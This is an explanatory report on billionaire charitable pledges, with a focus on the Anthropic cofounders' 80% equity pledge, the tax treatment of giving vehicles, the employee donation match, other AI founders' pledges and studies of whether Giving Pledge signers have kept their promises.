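# Founder wealth pledges and who directs the money, from the Giving Pledge to the AI companies

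## How founders promise and give away company shares

A wealth pledge is a public promise to give a stated share of one's fortune to charity, usually without legal force. Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett made the practice famous in 2010 with the Giving Pledge, which asks billionaires to give away most of their wealth. The practice has since reached the artificial intelligence (AI) industry. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that the seven cofounders of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, have promised 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the company's November 2026 stock market debut price. Almost none of that wealth is cash. What happens to it depends on when the founders can part with their shares and what kind of organisation receives them.

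### A fortune in unsold shares

Founders who get rich usually do so through stock rather than salary. They take a large block of shares when the company is new and nearly worthless, and those shares become a fortune if investors later value the company highly. *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each Anthropic cofounder holds about 240 million shares. *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) estimates that the seven holdings together were worth about $99 billion at the last price private investors had paid. At the public offering price of $83 a share, each founder's holding was worth about $20 billion. Over the first three days of trading, the stock fell from a close of $97.17 on November 19 to $87.64 on November 23, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026). That drop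 reduced the value of each founder's holding by about $2.3 billion. The dollar value of a percentage pledge therefore changes with the share price, so any estimate of it needs a date.

Founders have reasons to keep their stock. If they sell, they owe tax on almost the whole price, because they paid next to nothing for the shares. They can also lose control of the company, since ordinary shares carry votes. Anthropic has weakened the link between selling shares and losing control. Under the structure in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its stock market debut, a company that the cofounders own holds one special share with 50.1% of the general shareholder vote and no economic rights.

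A founder who wants to give shares away immediately may have to wait. Founders and staff usually earn their shares over several years, commonly four, through a process called vesting. Holders generally can't give away unvested shares, and they forfeit them if they leave early. Vested shares in a private company have few buyers, and the company can often block a transfer. A stock market debut, or initial public offering (IPO), eases these limits by creating a public market and a daily price.

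After a company goes public, a lockup temporarily bars insiders from selling or transferring most of their shares, which keeps heavy insider selling from pushing down the price. At Anthropic, the lockup lasts up to 180 days for most holders and up to 365 days for the cofounders. Either period can end sooner depending on the timing of quarterly results, and some of the cofounders' shares may be released around day 180. Pollard reported that many employees cannot sell or give away most of their stock until spring 2027.

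After that, Rule 144, the federal resale rule, still limits how many shares some holders can sell. In *Shares Eligible for Future Sale*, the law firm Cooley's model text for share prospectuses, the limit applies to directors, top executives and others who control the company. In any three months, they may sell no more than 1% of the outstanding shares of that class or the average weekly trading volume, whichever is greater. Other eligible holders are exempt once the company has been filing public reports for 90 days.

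### From Carnegie's essay to the Giving Pledge

The idea that a business fortune should go back to the public long predates the technology industry. In June 1889 the steel manufacturer Andrew Carnegie published an essay, "Wealth", in the *North American Review*. Carnegie saw three options for a rich man's surplus: leave it to his family, leave it to the public at his death, or give it away while he lived. He thought large inheritances harmed the heirs, and he distrusted bequests to the public because executors often defeated the donor's purpose and because a man who gives only at death gives what he could not have kept. He therefore preferred giving during life, with the rich man as trustee for his community, and wanted heavy estate taxes to push others to do the same. The essay's best-known line is "The man who dies thus rich dies disgraced." Carnegie later paid for more than 2,500 library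 buildings, and Lavin, in *Giving Pledge*, treats him as the forerunner of the billionaires' promise.

That promise grew out of a private dinner in 2009. Buffett and the Gateses drew up the guest list, and David Rockefeller hosted. *Has the Giving Pledge Changed Giving*, in The Chronicle of Philanthropy, reports that the guests had a combined wealth of roughly $130 billion and discussed how to give it away and how to get others to do the same. A year later, Buffett and the Gateses publicly asked American billionaires to give at least half of their wealth. They described the pledge as "a moral commitment to give, not a legal contract", in a statement that The Christian Science Monitor printed in *Bill Gates, Warren Buffett ask billionaires to pledge at least half*.

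The present wording differs slightly, committing signers to give "the majority" of their wealth to charitable causes, in their lifetimes or in their wills, according to the Giving Pledge's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The fact sheet listed over 250 signers from 30 countries in July 2026. According to the Giving Pledge's *Frequently Asked Questions*, signers must have a net worth of at least $1 billion, or would have that much if not for past giving. Gifts to a signer's own foundation or to donor-advised funds count towards the pledge, but donations to political parties and candidates do not. The organisation pools no money and describes itself as "not an oversight organization".

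These terms are loose. They set no date for measuring the wealth, so a signer worth $2 billion on joining and $20 billion at death might owe a little over $1 billion or a little over $10 billion. Signers can also leave the gift in a will, so they can give nothing for forty years and still keep the promise. Carnegie would have objected especially to this delay. Outsiders can't check whether a signer will follow through, since the signer can rewrite the will at any time.

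### Five routes for $100 million in shares

Suppose a founder wants to give away $100 million in publicly traded shares. The founder paid almost nothing for them and has held them for more than a year. The founder has an income of $200 million a year, mostly from selling other stock, and makes no other gifts.

Selling the shares would cost $23.8 million in federal tax, from a 20% tax on the gain and a 3.8% surtax on investment income. Giving them to charity avoids that tax and also lets the founder deduct the gift from taxable income. For publicly traded stock, the deduction is the full market value, including the untaxed gain.

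The One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025 reduced the tax deduction for charitable gifts. Since January 2026, donors have been unable to deduct the first 0.5% of their income that they give, and those in the top bracket save 35 cents per dollar deducted, down from 37. This 0.5% floor covers gifts of every kind, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *New Limitations on Charitable Deductions Take Effect in 2026* (2025). Under older limits that still apply, a donor can deduct appreciated shares worth up to 30% of income in one year if they go to a public charity, or up to 20% if they go to a private foundation, and can carry any excess forward for five years.

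Under the method in *Year-End Charitable Planning* (Santoro and Hellmuth, 2025), this founder can deduct $59 million in the first year and $40 million in the second if the gift goes to a public charity. Deducting the same $99 million takes three years if it goes to a foundation. At 35 cents on the dollar, the deduction saves the founder about $34.7 million in tax, compared with $37 million under the old rules. Even with both tax breaks, the founder ends up about $42 million worse off than if they had sold the shares and kept the cash.

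| Route | Who controls the money afterwards | Required payout | Public record | Federal tax saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private foundation | A board, often the founder and family | About 5% of assets a year | Annual return showing assets, donors and grants | $23.8m, plus $34.7m over three years |
| Donor-advised fund | The host charity, on the founder's advice | None | The host's combined figures, not single accounts | $23.8m, plus $34.7m over two years |
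| Philanthropic LLC | The founder | None | None | None until the shares go on to a charity |
| Operating charity | The charity's board | None | Annual return without donors' names | $23.8m, plus $34.7m over two years |
| Advocacy nonprofit | The group's board | None | Annual return without donors' names | $23.8m |

Both savings depend on the founder's circumstances. A founder who draws a $1 million salary and sells nothing could deduct at most about $1.8 million of the $100 million before the carryover ran out. The $23.8 million is saved only if the founder would otherwise have sold the shares. The Tax Policy Center (2025), a Washington research group, points out that gains on shares held until death escape income tax even if the shares never go to charity. A 40% estate tax may still apply to a large fortune at that point, but bequests to charity reduce it.

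A **private foundation** is a charity funded mainly by one person, family or company. The founder can chair the board and choose every grant. In return, foundations face stricter rules than other charities. The Congressional Research Service's *Tax Issues Relating to Charitable Contributions and Organizations* (2026) lists penalties for self-dealing, for lobbying and for holding too much of one business. The last of these matters to founders because a foundation and its insiders generally may not keep more than 20% of a company's voting stock between them. The foundation also pays a 1.39% tax on investment income, or about $1.4 million if it sells all the donated shares.

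The 5% rule requires the foundation to spend roughly $5 million a year from this gift, with each year's amount due by the end of the following year. Reasonable running costs count towards the total. If the investments earn a little more than 5% a year, the $100 million never shrinks. A donor who gives a foundation stock without a public market can generally deduct only what they paid for it, so a founder who gives shares before the company goes public may be able to deduct almost nothing.

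To use a **donor-advised fund**, a founder opens an account at a public charity, often one set up by a financial firm, and recommends grants from it. The gift is irrevocable and the charity legally owns the money, but the Congressional Research Service describes general agreement that the charity almost always follows the donor's recommendations. The founder gets the whole tax benefit on the day of the transfer, and no law sets a deadline for granting the money. In 2023, donor-advised funds granted $54.8 billion in total and held $282.9 billion in assets, but any one account can go years without making a grant. Donors can deduct the appraised value of private shares given to a donor-advised fund but not to a foundation, which suits people at companies that have not yet gone public.

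**Philanthropic LLC.** A founder can own an ordinary limited liability company (LLC) whose purpose is giving. Tax law generally treats a company with a single owner as part of that owner, so moving $100 million in shares into it is not a gift. The founder saves no tax, can take the shares back, and may use them to invest in start-ups, lobby or support candidates. Companies can use the form too, as Anthropic does with its Public Benefit Fund, a wholly owned LLC, according to Canelakes. The Giving Pledge accepts signers' own "philanthropic vehicles" without defining them, so founders could count money they still control.

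An **operating charity**, such as a food bank, hospital or research institute, does the work itself. Founders give up the most control when they give to one. A written agreement can restrict the gift to a purpose, such as a new laboratory. Otherwise the charity's board decides how to use it. The law does not require even an operating charity to spend the money, so a university may add all of a $100 million gift to its endowment and spend a few per cent a year.

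**Advocacy nonprofits** under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code may lobby without limit and do some election work, as long as politics is not their main activity. Donors can't deduct their gifts, and the IRS's guide for donors, *Publication 526 (2025), Charitable Contributions*, lists civic leagues and lobbying groups as non-deductible. A founder who gives shares instead of cash still avoids capital gains tax, and since 2015 Congress has exempted gifts to these groups from gift tax. The group can sell the stock and generally keep the full $100 million. Since 2020 it has not had to give its donors' names even to the IRS.

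### Promised, transferred, granted, spent

News reports tend to use "given" for any of four events. A founder who has only *promised* money can back out. In the filing for its debut, Anthropic calls its cofounders' pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, as Canelakes reported. Money is *transferred* when the shares irrevocably leave the founder's ownership, which is also when the tax benefit arises. The founder no longer owns the wealth but may run the body that receives it. The Facebook cofounder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, transferred their Anthropic stake in 2025 to a nonprofit that they have not named. Money is *granted* when a foundation or fund pays a working charity, and *spent* when that charity hires a nurse or buys food. When a founder gives directly to an operating charity, the transfer and the grant are a single step.

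The gap between the second event and the third can be wide. *Giving Pledge at 15* (Institute for Policy Studies, 2025) estimated that $164 billion of the $206 billion given by the pledge's original signers went first to private foundations.

In November 2026 Anthropic pledged $50 million, through 2027, to a donor-advised fund at the San Francisco Foundation for local nonprofits. The first $500,000 went to a food bank and three other recipients. At that point, the headline "Anthropic commits $50 million" would have been accurate, although only 1% of the money had reached nonprofits and the food bank had yet to spend its share on groceries.

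Adding the stages together inflates the total. If $100 million passes from a founder to a foundation, then to a donor-advised fund and then to a hospital, three organisations can each report receiving $100 million. The Congressional Research Service cites 2024 estimates in which foundations received 12% of all American giving and supplied 19% of it, so national figures can also count the same dollar twice, once when it enters a foundation and again when it leaves.

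The law also gives foundations a long time to distribute money, and it sets no deadline for donor-advised funds. A cofounder who waits out Anthropic's full lockup could endow a foundation in December 2027. The foundation would have until the end of 2029, three years after the debut, to pay out the 5% for its first full year, or about $5 million on a gift of $100 million.

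## What AI founders and staff have promised

News reports usually reduce a wealth pledge to a percentage and a dollar figure. Neither shows how much charities will receive, or when. Seven questions bring out what is missing:

1. Whom does it bind? A founder's promise does not commit a spouse, an heir or a business partner.
2. What share have they promised? Someone who promises "most" of a fortune can stop at 51%.
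3. What is it a share of? The base could be everything the person owns, their stock in one company, or whatever stock they still hold on the day they give.
4. By when must they give it? Without a deadline, nobody can call the gift late.
5. Through which vehicle? A founder who moves shares into a philanthropic LLC still owns them, while a founder who gives them to a hospital does not.
6. Can they revoke it? If they can, the promise may not survive a divorce, a quarrel or a fall in the share price.
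7. Who can check? Outsiders need a record of what the person owned and what they gave.

### The Anthropic cofounders

Seven people have individually made Anthropic's best-known promise: Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president; and Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Chris Olah. Benjamin Mann has worked there since the founding, and people often call him a cofounder. As Lichtenberg noted, Anthropic's filing does not call him one. The filing also does not disclose his stake, so it is unclear whether he has made the same promise.

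The promised share is 80%, but the cofounders have described the base in two ways. In a January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei wrote that all of them had pledged to donate 80% of "our wealth". The October filing, which Sataua quotes, has them dedicating "80% of their personal equity in Anthropic to philanthropic causes". The widely reported value of the pledge rests on the filing's version:

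1.69 billion shares × 0.8 × $83 = about $112 billion

The seven held those 1.69 billion shares, roughly 10% of the company, at the end of September 2026, so the promised part is about 8% of the company. The count includes some 20 million stock options and soon-to-vest stock units, and holders must pay to exercise options, so the true figure is slightly lower. The share price makes a much larger difference: the promised shares were worth about $151 billion at the first public trade on November 19, at $111.50 a share, and about $111 billion at the November 24 close of $81.91. Both values assume that buyers would take about 1.35 billion shares at the day's price, which is more than the 1.127 billion Anthropic sold in its entire record-breaking debut (Anthropic, 2026).

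Whether the pledge covers "wealth" or "equity" already affects how much the cofounders owe charity. Each sold 3,378,378 shares in the offering for about $280 million, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026). If the pledge covers wealth, the seven owe 80% of what remains of their combined $1.96 billion after tax. If it covers equity in Anthropic, they may owe nothing on the sale proceeds, depending on the date they use to measure the equity.

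So far the difference is small, since each cofounder sold only about 1.4% of their stake, but it could become large. Suppose a cofounder with 240 million shares sells half of them before giving anything away. The pledge requires a gift of 192 million shares if it is measured against the original stake, but only 96 million if it is measured against what is left. In the second case, charities would receive about $8 billion less at the offer price. There is no sign that any of the seven intends to read the pledge the second way, but they could rule it out by naming a date or a number of shares.

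The cofounders have set no deadline either. The lockup only limits how early they can start. It ends by November 18, 2027, or sooner if Anthropic reports its third-quarter results before then. They may sell up to 29% of their holdings earlier, once Anthropic has reported its first-quarter results, according to *Anthropic Founders Are Cashing Out While the Stock Tanks* (Tangermann, 2026). For the seven together, that is about $40 billion of stock at the offer price, or more than a third of what they have promised. Spring 2027 will therefore give the first real evidence of their intentions. If they give nothing away then, they will not have broken the pledge, but the lockup will no longer explain the delay.

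The cofounders can give away most of their shares without losing control of the company. Each has a say in how the special share's 50.1% of the vote is cast while they remain in the Founder LLC, which holds the share. To remain, a cofounder must keep at least 2% of the ordinary voting shares they held at the debut. For someone with 240 million such shares, the minimum is 4.8 million, worth about $400 million at the offer price. Fulfilling the 80% pledge would leave them with 48 million, ten times the minimum.

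The special share does not give the cofounders complete control, because the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can elect a majority of the board. But in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from a close reading of the filing that the cofounders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely, and that together with employees they can overrule the Trust. He expects the Trust to run the company only once enough of them have left. Amodei's essay presents the pledge as a response to the danger of extreme concentrations of wealth, but even if all seven cofounders keep it, they will still have most of their power over the company.

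The cofounders have kept nearly every choice of vehicle open. They may use charities, private foundations, donor-advised funds or "other philanthropic vehicles", a phrase loose enough to cover an LLC that a founder owns outright. The change of verb between the two texts also gives them more room. A founder has to part with shares to *donate* them, but could claim to have *dedicated* shares to philanthropy while still owning them. Lawyers may have chosen "dedicated" only out of caution, but it commits the founders to less.

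The cofounders have not defined "philanthropic causes" or named recipients. According to Pollard, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 20 that at least one cofounder would soon donate to Trump Accounts, a federal programme of investment accounts for children.

Anthropic told investors that its cofounders' pledges are not legally binding and can be revoked. The contracts published with the filing are consistent with this. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists the 33 exhibits, which include the company's plan for matching staff donations but no pledge agreement by the cofounders. A cofounder who revoked a pledge would face only damage to their reputation.

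Dario Amodei has already given away some of his shares irrevocably. The filing lists him with 245 million shares, but donor-advised funds own 4.6 million of them, worth about $380 million at the offer price. If he counts these towards the pledge, he has transferred a little over 2% of what he promised. He still controls their votes, because the two charities that hold the shares gave him irrevocable proxies. He was also interested in giving before he became rich. Kaplan recalls that when he and Amodei were doctoral students, they spent a car ride to a fellowship event discussing which charitable causes could do the most good. The transfer and this early interest don't guarantee that Amodei will give more, but they are better evidence that he will than the pledge alone.

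Outsiders can check some of the giving that follows. Directors and executive officers of a US public company must report gifts of its shares within two business days, so anyone will be able to count the shares that Dario or Daniela Amodei gives away. The report does not have to name the recipient. If the recipient is a private foundation, its annual return will eventually show the gift and the later grants, but if it is a donor-advised fund, outsiders can't trace the gift any further. And if the promise is really 80% of wealth, outsiders can't work out the total, because none of the seven has to publish what else they own.

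### The staff and the company match

Anthropic's employees have promised less stock than its cofounders, but on more definite terms. Under a matching programme, an employee pledges part of their shares to charity and the company adds new shares. People who joined between 2021 and 2024 could pledge up to half of their equity grant, and Anthropic would add three shares for each one pledged. Those who joined from 2025 onwards could pledge only up to a quarter, and Anthropic would add one share for each. Staff who had already pledged appear to have kept the earlier terms.

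When an early employee pledges the maximum, the company must issue new stock equal to one and a half times the original grant. For later employees, the cut reduced this to a quarter of the grant.

Take an employee with 100,000 vested shares, worth $8.3 million at the offer price, who pledges as much as the programme will match:

| | Joined in 2023 | Joined in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Shares the employee pledges | 50,000 | 25,000 |
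| Shares Anthropic adds | 150,000 | 25,000 |
| Shares that reach charity | 200,000 | 50,000 |
| Value to charity at $83 | $16.6m | $4.15m |
| Shares the employee keeps | 50,000 | 75,000 |

Charity receives twice the value of the 2023 hire's original holding, and the employee still keeps half of that holding. The employee also gives up less than the pledged shares' full value, because selling them would have left only about $3.2 million after federal tax at 23.8%, assuming the employee had paid almost nothing for the 50,000 shares. Charity therefore gets more than $5 for every dollar the employee could have kept, before any income tax deduction. Few donors get such terms, which helps explain why so many staff have signed up.

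About half of the company's 5,300 employees take part, Canelakes reported. TechCrunch estimated that they had pledged about $23 billion in stock at roughly $95 a share, and that the company would add about $53 billion. The pledges therefore cover around 240 million shares, about as many as a single cofounder owns. The two dollar figures imply an average match of about 2.3 shares for each one pledged. That average requires roughly two-thirds of the pledged stock to earn the 3-to-1 rate, so early employees account for most of the money.

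Other shareholders bear the cost of the match. The Information's *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* describes a non-cash expense in the figures that Anthropic shared with prospective investors. Each new share slightly reduces the fraction of the company that every existing share represents. At $95 a share, a $53 billion match requires about 560 million shares. Anthropic had about 13.4 billion shares outstanding after the debut, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). If all of the match were still to come, an investor with 1% of Anthropic would end up with about 0.96%. Investors' voting power would shrink less, because the company pays the match in Class N stock, which generally carries no votes.

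Anthropic's matching plan is among the contracts it filed with regulators, so the company's promise has a written basis that the cofounders' pledge lacks. An employee's gift becomes final when a charity takes ownership of the shares. Many staff will give through donor-advised funds, and Anthropic works with providers such as Daffy. TechCrunch's $23 billion estimate covers pledged stock and doesn't show how much charities already own.

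The lockup is holding back most of the rest, but it loosens in stages. Staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading, according to *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026). MarketWatch counted up to 315 million shares that employees, consultants and insiders other than the cofounders could sell that day. Four more releases, between December 15, 2026 and February 2, 2027, free up to 1.3 billion shares across the company's shareholders. Another 1.7 billion follow the annual results. These releases set the earliest dates for large gifts, but the lockup does not require anyone to sell or give away shares once they are released.

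The programme also limits what staff can support, because pledged stock goes to charities under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, not to advocacy nonprofits. An employee who pledged in 2022 and has since decided that lobbying for AI laws would do more good has to fund it from the half of their stock they didn't pledge.

The match also gives employees a stronger interest in the share price. The 2023 hire in the example keeps 50,000 shares, but the value of another 200,000 going to charity also depends on Anthropic's success. An employee who cares deeply about those causes could find it harder to back a costly safety measure, even if they have little interest in personal wealth. This bias is possible but has not been demonstrated.

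Some outside donors have changed their plans before the money has arrived. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports an argument that Jeff Kaufman, a director at the biosecurity group SecureBio Detection, made in December 2025 to fellow effective altruists, who try to work out which giving does the most good. Kaufman argued that a dollar given now is worth more if a great deal of money will reach the same charities next year. The reasoning is sound if the money comes on time, but if it is late, donors who gave early will have less left to fill the gap.

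### Other AI fortunes

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, signed the Giving Pledge in May 2024 with his husband, Oliver Mulherin. The pledge's standard terms commit them to giving away more than half of their wealth during their lives or in their wills. In their letter, they thank the people whose work made their success possible. They state a broad aim of supporting technology that helps create abundance, but name no charity, date or giving vehicle.

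Altman's pledge was small in dollars by the standards of the industry. Forbes put his fortune at about $1 billion around the time he signed, so the minimum gift was about $500 million, compared with an average of $16 billion for each Anthropic cofounder at the offer price. Most of his money came from investments in other companies, and he received no shares when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. But his pledge covers all his wealth, including any he acquires later. If OpenAI gave him shares worth $10 billion, the minimum would rise to about $5.5 billion. As the filing words it, the Anthropic cofounders' pledge covers any rise in Anthropic's share price but not any fortune they make elsewhere.

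Elon Musk has made the largest promise of any AI founder by dollar value. He signed the Giving Pledge in 2012, eleven years before he started the AI company xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. He pledged the majority of his whole fortune, including his AI holdings and his stock in SpaceX and the carmaker Tesla. That fortune runs to several hundred billion dollars, and half of it would exceed the Anthropic cofounders' promise at the offer price, although they promised a larger share of their wealth. Musk has a private foundation, the Musk Foundation, but the pledge doesn't require him to use it or to give by any date before his death. His promise is no firmer than theirs on timing or enforcement.

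OpenAI's other founders do not appear to have made public pledges of this kind. The company's main charitable wealth is the stake held by the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees it. The founders never owned that stake, so they could not have pledged it.

Jensen Huang, whose stake in the chipmaker Nvidia has made him one of the richest people in the AI industry, also appears to have made no public pledge. He and his wife, Lori, have a family foundation, so the lack of a pledge does not mean they don't give. But without one, outsiders have no stated share, or base for calculating it, against which to judge the couple's giving.

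The same is true of the founders of Google DeepMind, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. They sold their company to Google in 2014, long before the recent rise in AI valuations, so they have no founders' stake in DeepMind to pledge. Suleyman co-founded another AI company, Inflection AI, in 2022.

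## How many past pledges have been kept

The Giving Pledge has the longest record for judging the AI founders' promises, because its first signers joined in 2010 and some have since died. The organisation does not track whether signers have given what they pledged. The fullest outside attempt to do so comes from the Institute for Policy Studies, a progressive research group in Washington. *The Giving Pledge at 15* (Collins, DeVaan and colleagues, 2025) found that only one living couple among the original signers who are still billionaires had given away half of their wealth. Of the 22 American signers who had died, 8 had done so. Both results depend heavily on which signers were included and how their wealth was measured.

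### How the count works

By July 2025, 256 individuals, couples and families had signed, 194 of them American. The authors treated a couple or family that signed together as one signer. They concentrated on the 57 American signers of 2010, whose giving the press had followed for fifteen years, and on American signers from any year who had died. They scored each signer with a simple formula:

share given = gifts ÷ (current wealth + gifts)

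The calculation adds the gifts back to current wealth because donors would be at least that much richer if they had given nothing. John and Laura Arnold, the couple who passed the test, had given $4.76 billion and had $2.93 billion left, so they had given 62% of the combined amount.

The wealth figures are Forbes estimates from April 2025. The gift figures come from foundations' tax returns, lists of large donors, a commercial database and press reports. Where possible, they exclude gifts that had been announced but not transferred. A gift to the signer's own foundation counts in full, even if the foundation had not yet granted the money to anyone.

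| American signers | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Signed in 2010, alive, still billionaires | 32 | 1 had given half |
| Signed in 2010, alive, no longer billionaires | 11 | Not scored |
| Signed in any year, now dead | 22 | 8 had given half, 13 had not |

The 32 remaining billionaires were worth a combined $908 billion. Their combined fortune had grown by 283% since 2010, or 166% after inflation, and only three of them had become poorer. They had given away 17.8% of their combined wealth, or about $197 billion. The pledge's founders, Buffett, Gates and French Gates, gave about $113 billion of that. Without them, the share falls to roughly 12%.

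The original signers gave $164 billion to private foundations and at least $5 billion to donor-advised funds. That leaves about $37 billion of their $206 billion, or 18%, for working charities and everything else. The 44 foundations that belonged to living original signers held $120 billion in 2023, but their median payout rate that year was 9.2%, nearly twice the legal minimum.

### What the headline numbers leave out

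News reports have misstated these results. *Bill and Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett's Giving Pledge* (Lutz 2025) ran under a headline saying that only 9 of the 256 signers had followed through. The nine are the Arnolds and the eight dead signers. Only 54 of the 256 signers, counted as people or families, were scored, so the right fraction is 9 of 54, or 17%.

The unscored group includes some people who may have kept their promise. Collins and colleagues judged that seven of the original signers had dropped below a billion dollars largely because of their giving. They include David and Barbara Green, who gave away ownership of their retail chain, Hobby Lobby, in 2022. If all seven have given half, the tally for living original signers rises from 1 of 32 to 8 of 43, which is the upper limit. Many of the seven started with barely more than a billion dollars, so a fairly modest gift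 could have taken them below that mark.

No living signer has broken the pledge yet, because it can be fulfilled through a will. Buffett falls short on the 2025 count, but Fortune (2025) reported that he plans to leave most of his remaining $150 billion to his three children's foundations. Gates has said he will give 99% of what he has left to the Gates Foundation. If they carry out those plans, both will easily pass 50%. According to an estimate in the 2025 count, the living signers would have to give another $367 billion to reach half today. Buffett, Gates and French Gates account for about a quarter of that sum.

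The date at which wealth is measured matters even more. Growth of 283% implies that the 32 signers were worth about $237 billion in 2010. Half of that is $119 billion, or about $171 billion in 2024 dollars, and they have given about $197 billion. The group as a whole has therefore already given what it promised if the pledge is measured against wealth at signing, although many individual signers have not. Collins and colleagues had good reason to use current wealth, since a pledge that can be fulfilled in a will most naturally refers to what the signer owns at death. By that measure, the group has given barely a third of what it owes.

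Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan were worth $4 billion when they signed the Giving Pledge, and have since given $9.8 billion, more than twice that amount. By the paper's formula, their gifts came to 5% of their wealth in March 2025. By July, their fortune had reached $243 billion, and the same gifts came to 4%.

The formula can also make a signer who loses money look more generous. The Texas oil investor T. Boone Pickens, one of the eight who met the pledge, gave away about $1 billion and died with $500 million, so his share was 67%. His wealth had peaked at $4 billion in 2007. Part of the difference went to charity, but the financial crisis also wiped out about half the value of his investments.

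Gaps in the data mostly lower the scores, because donors can give anonymously or through vehicles that disclose little. The investor Ken Langone and his wife, Elaine, prefer to give without publicity, so the $371 million counted for them is probably too low. But secrecy is unlikely to explain the whole shortfall. The Langones have $8.9 billion left, so they would need to have given more than $8 billion in secret to have given away half their wealth.

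Counting gifts made before signing raises the scores. Ted Turner, the founder of CNN, gets credit for the $1 billion he committed to support the United Nations in 1998, twelve years before he signed. Such gifts show how generous a person is, but the pledge cannot have caused them.

### The dead signers

Signers who have died are the better test, because they can no longer put off giving. Collins and colleagues found that the average dead signer had given away 43% of their wealth. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Is the Giving Pledge Living Up to Its Potential?* (2025) names the eight who gave away at least half. They are Pickens; Chuck Feeney, who gave away his whole fortune while alive; the hotel heir Barron Hilton; Victoria Sant; Lorry Lokey; and three couples, the Sandlers, the Stanleys and the Stowerses.

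The figures for this group are less reliable than those for living signers. The eight successes and 13 failures account for only 21 of the 22 signers. Combined wealth at death is listed as $43.4 billion for all 22 but $59 billion for just 14, so at least one of those totals is wrong.

The formula, as described, also double-counts bequests. It treats a bequest as giving and then adds it to the person's final net worth, which already includes the money. Someone who gave nothing in life and left an entire $2 billion fortune to charity would score only 50%, and someone who left half would score 33% and fail. The formula cannot have been applied to everyone, because the 77% reported for Hilton does not fit it. The figure for the banker David Rockefeller, roughly a third, does. He gave about $1 billion in life and $700 million from an estate of $3.3 billion, so he would score 40% without the double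 count. That is still below half, but the correction might let another signer near the threshold pass.

Large estates also take years to settle. The Microsoft cofounder Paul Allen gave away $2 billion during his life and had $20 billion when he died in 2018. Collins and colleagues could trace only about another $1 billion from his estate to charity. Fortune's *American giving hit $617 billion in 2025* (2026) reports a further bequest of $3.1 billion, paid seven years after his death. The total is now about $6 billion, while half his fortune would be roughly $11 billion. The rest of his estate may still make up the difference.

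The sample excludes two signers whom the Giving Pledge had removed: Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and the banker Denny Sanford. Sanford was removed in 2023 after an investigation into alleged possession of child pornography, over which prosecutors brought no charges. He kept giving and ranked 14th among American donors in 2025, according to Fortune (2026). Excluding him takes a large donor out of a small sample for reasons unrelated to his giving.

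### Counting only what reaches charities

Forbes uses a stricter definition of giving. It counts only money that has been paid out, not gifts still held in the donor's foundation. On this basis the Arnolds have given 44%, according to the newsletter Build With Bracket, which means that none of the 32 has yet reached half.

In the table below, the 2025 column applies the Institute's formula to the gifts and wealth that Collins and colleagues list. The 2026 column gives Forbes's shares. ProPakistani's *Many US Wealthiest Billionaires Are Also World’s Least Charitable to the Public* (2026) reports those for Buffett, Zuckerberg, Larry Ellison and Elon Musk, and Lake's *George Soros never signed the Giving Pledge* (2026) reports the figure for the investor George Soros.

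| Donor | Signed | Including gifts to own foundation, 2025 | Paid out only, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| John and Laura Arnold | 2010 | 62% | 44% |
| MacKenzie Scott | 2019 | 44% | 46% |
| Warren Buffett | 2010 | 25% | 32% |
| Mark Zuckerberg | 2010 | 5% | 2.8% |
| Elon Musk | 2012 | 2% | 0.06% |
| Larry Ellison | 2010 | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| George Soros | Never | Not scored | 76% |

Buffett and Scott score higher in 2026 partly because they gave billions more between the two counts. The counts differ most for Musk. Collins and colleagues credit him with $8.4 billion, most of it sent to his own foundation or to donor-advised funds, while Forbes credits him with $0.5 billion.

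Soros has committed $32 billion to his Open Society Foundations, and Forbes estimated in 2024 that the foundations had distributed $21 billion of it. He has not signed the Giving Pledge, but he has given a larger share than any signer in the table.

### The argument over the study

Collins and colleagues openly call for Congress to tax large fortunes more heavily and to make foundations pay out faster, and they describe the pledge as "unfulfilled, unfulfillable". Collins, an heir to the Oscar Mayer meat fortune, gave away his inheritance in 1986.

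Their position is clearest in their estimate of what the pledge could cost the public. They calculate that the Treasury could lose as much as $272 billion in tax if the living signers gave the missing $367 billion. They reach that figure by applying the highest tax saving they cite, 74%, to every dollar given, yet they call it conservative. Their counts of who has given half do not depend on this estimate, and they have published the data behind those counts.

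The Giving Pledge called the picture misleading. A spokesperson told Fortune that the study relied on incomplete data and excluded "gifts made to foundations and other intermediaries", as Lutz reported. The first complaint is fair, and the study acknowledges that its data are incomplete. The second is wrong, because foundation gifts make up 80% of the giving the study counted, and the Arnolds pass only because of them. *Peter Thiel is actively convincing billionaires to abandon the Giving Pledge* (Angelo, 2026) reports that the pledge's interim head, Taryn Jensen, said in March 2026 that many signers had already met their commitments. She gave no number or names. The organisation could settle much of the argument by asking its members whether they have met their commitments and publishing the answers.

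Critics on the right have not disputed the Institute's figures. *A report on the Giving Pledge*, from the conservative charity watchdog Capital Research Center, labels the Institute left of centre but repeats its figures. The investor Peter Thiel objects to the pledge itself. He has urged signers to withdraw and warned Musk that his money would end up with left-wing nonprofits.

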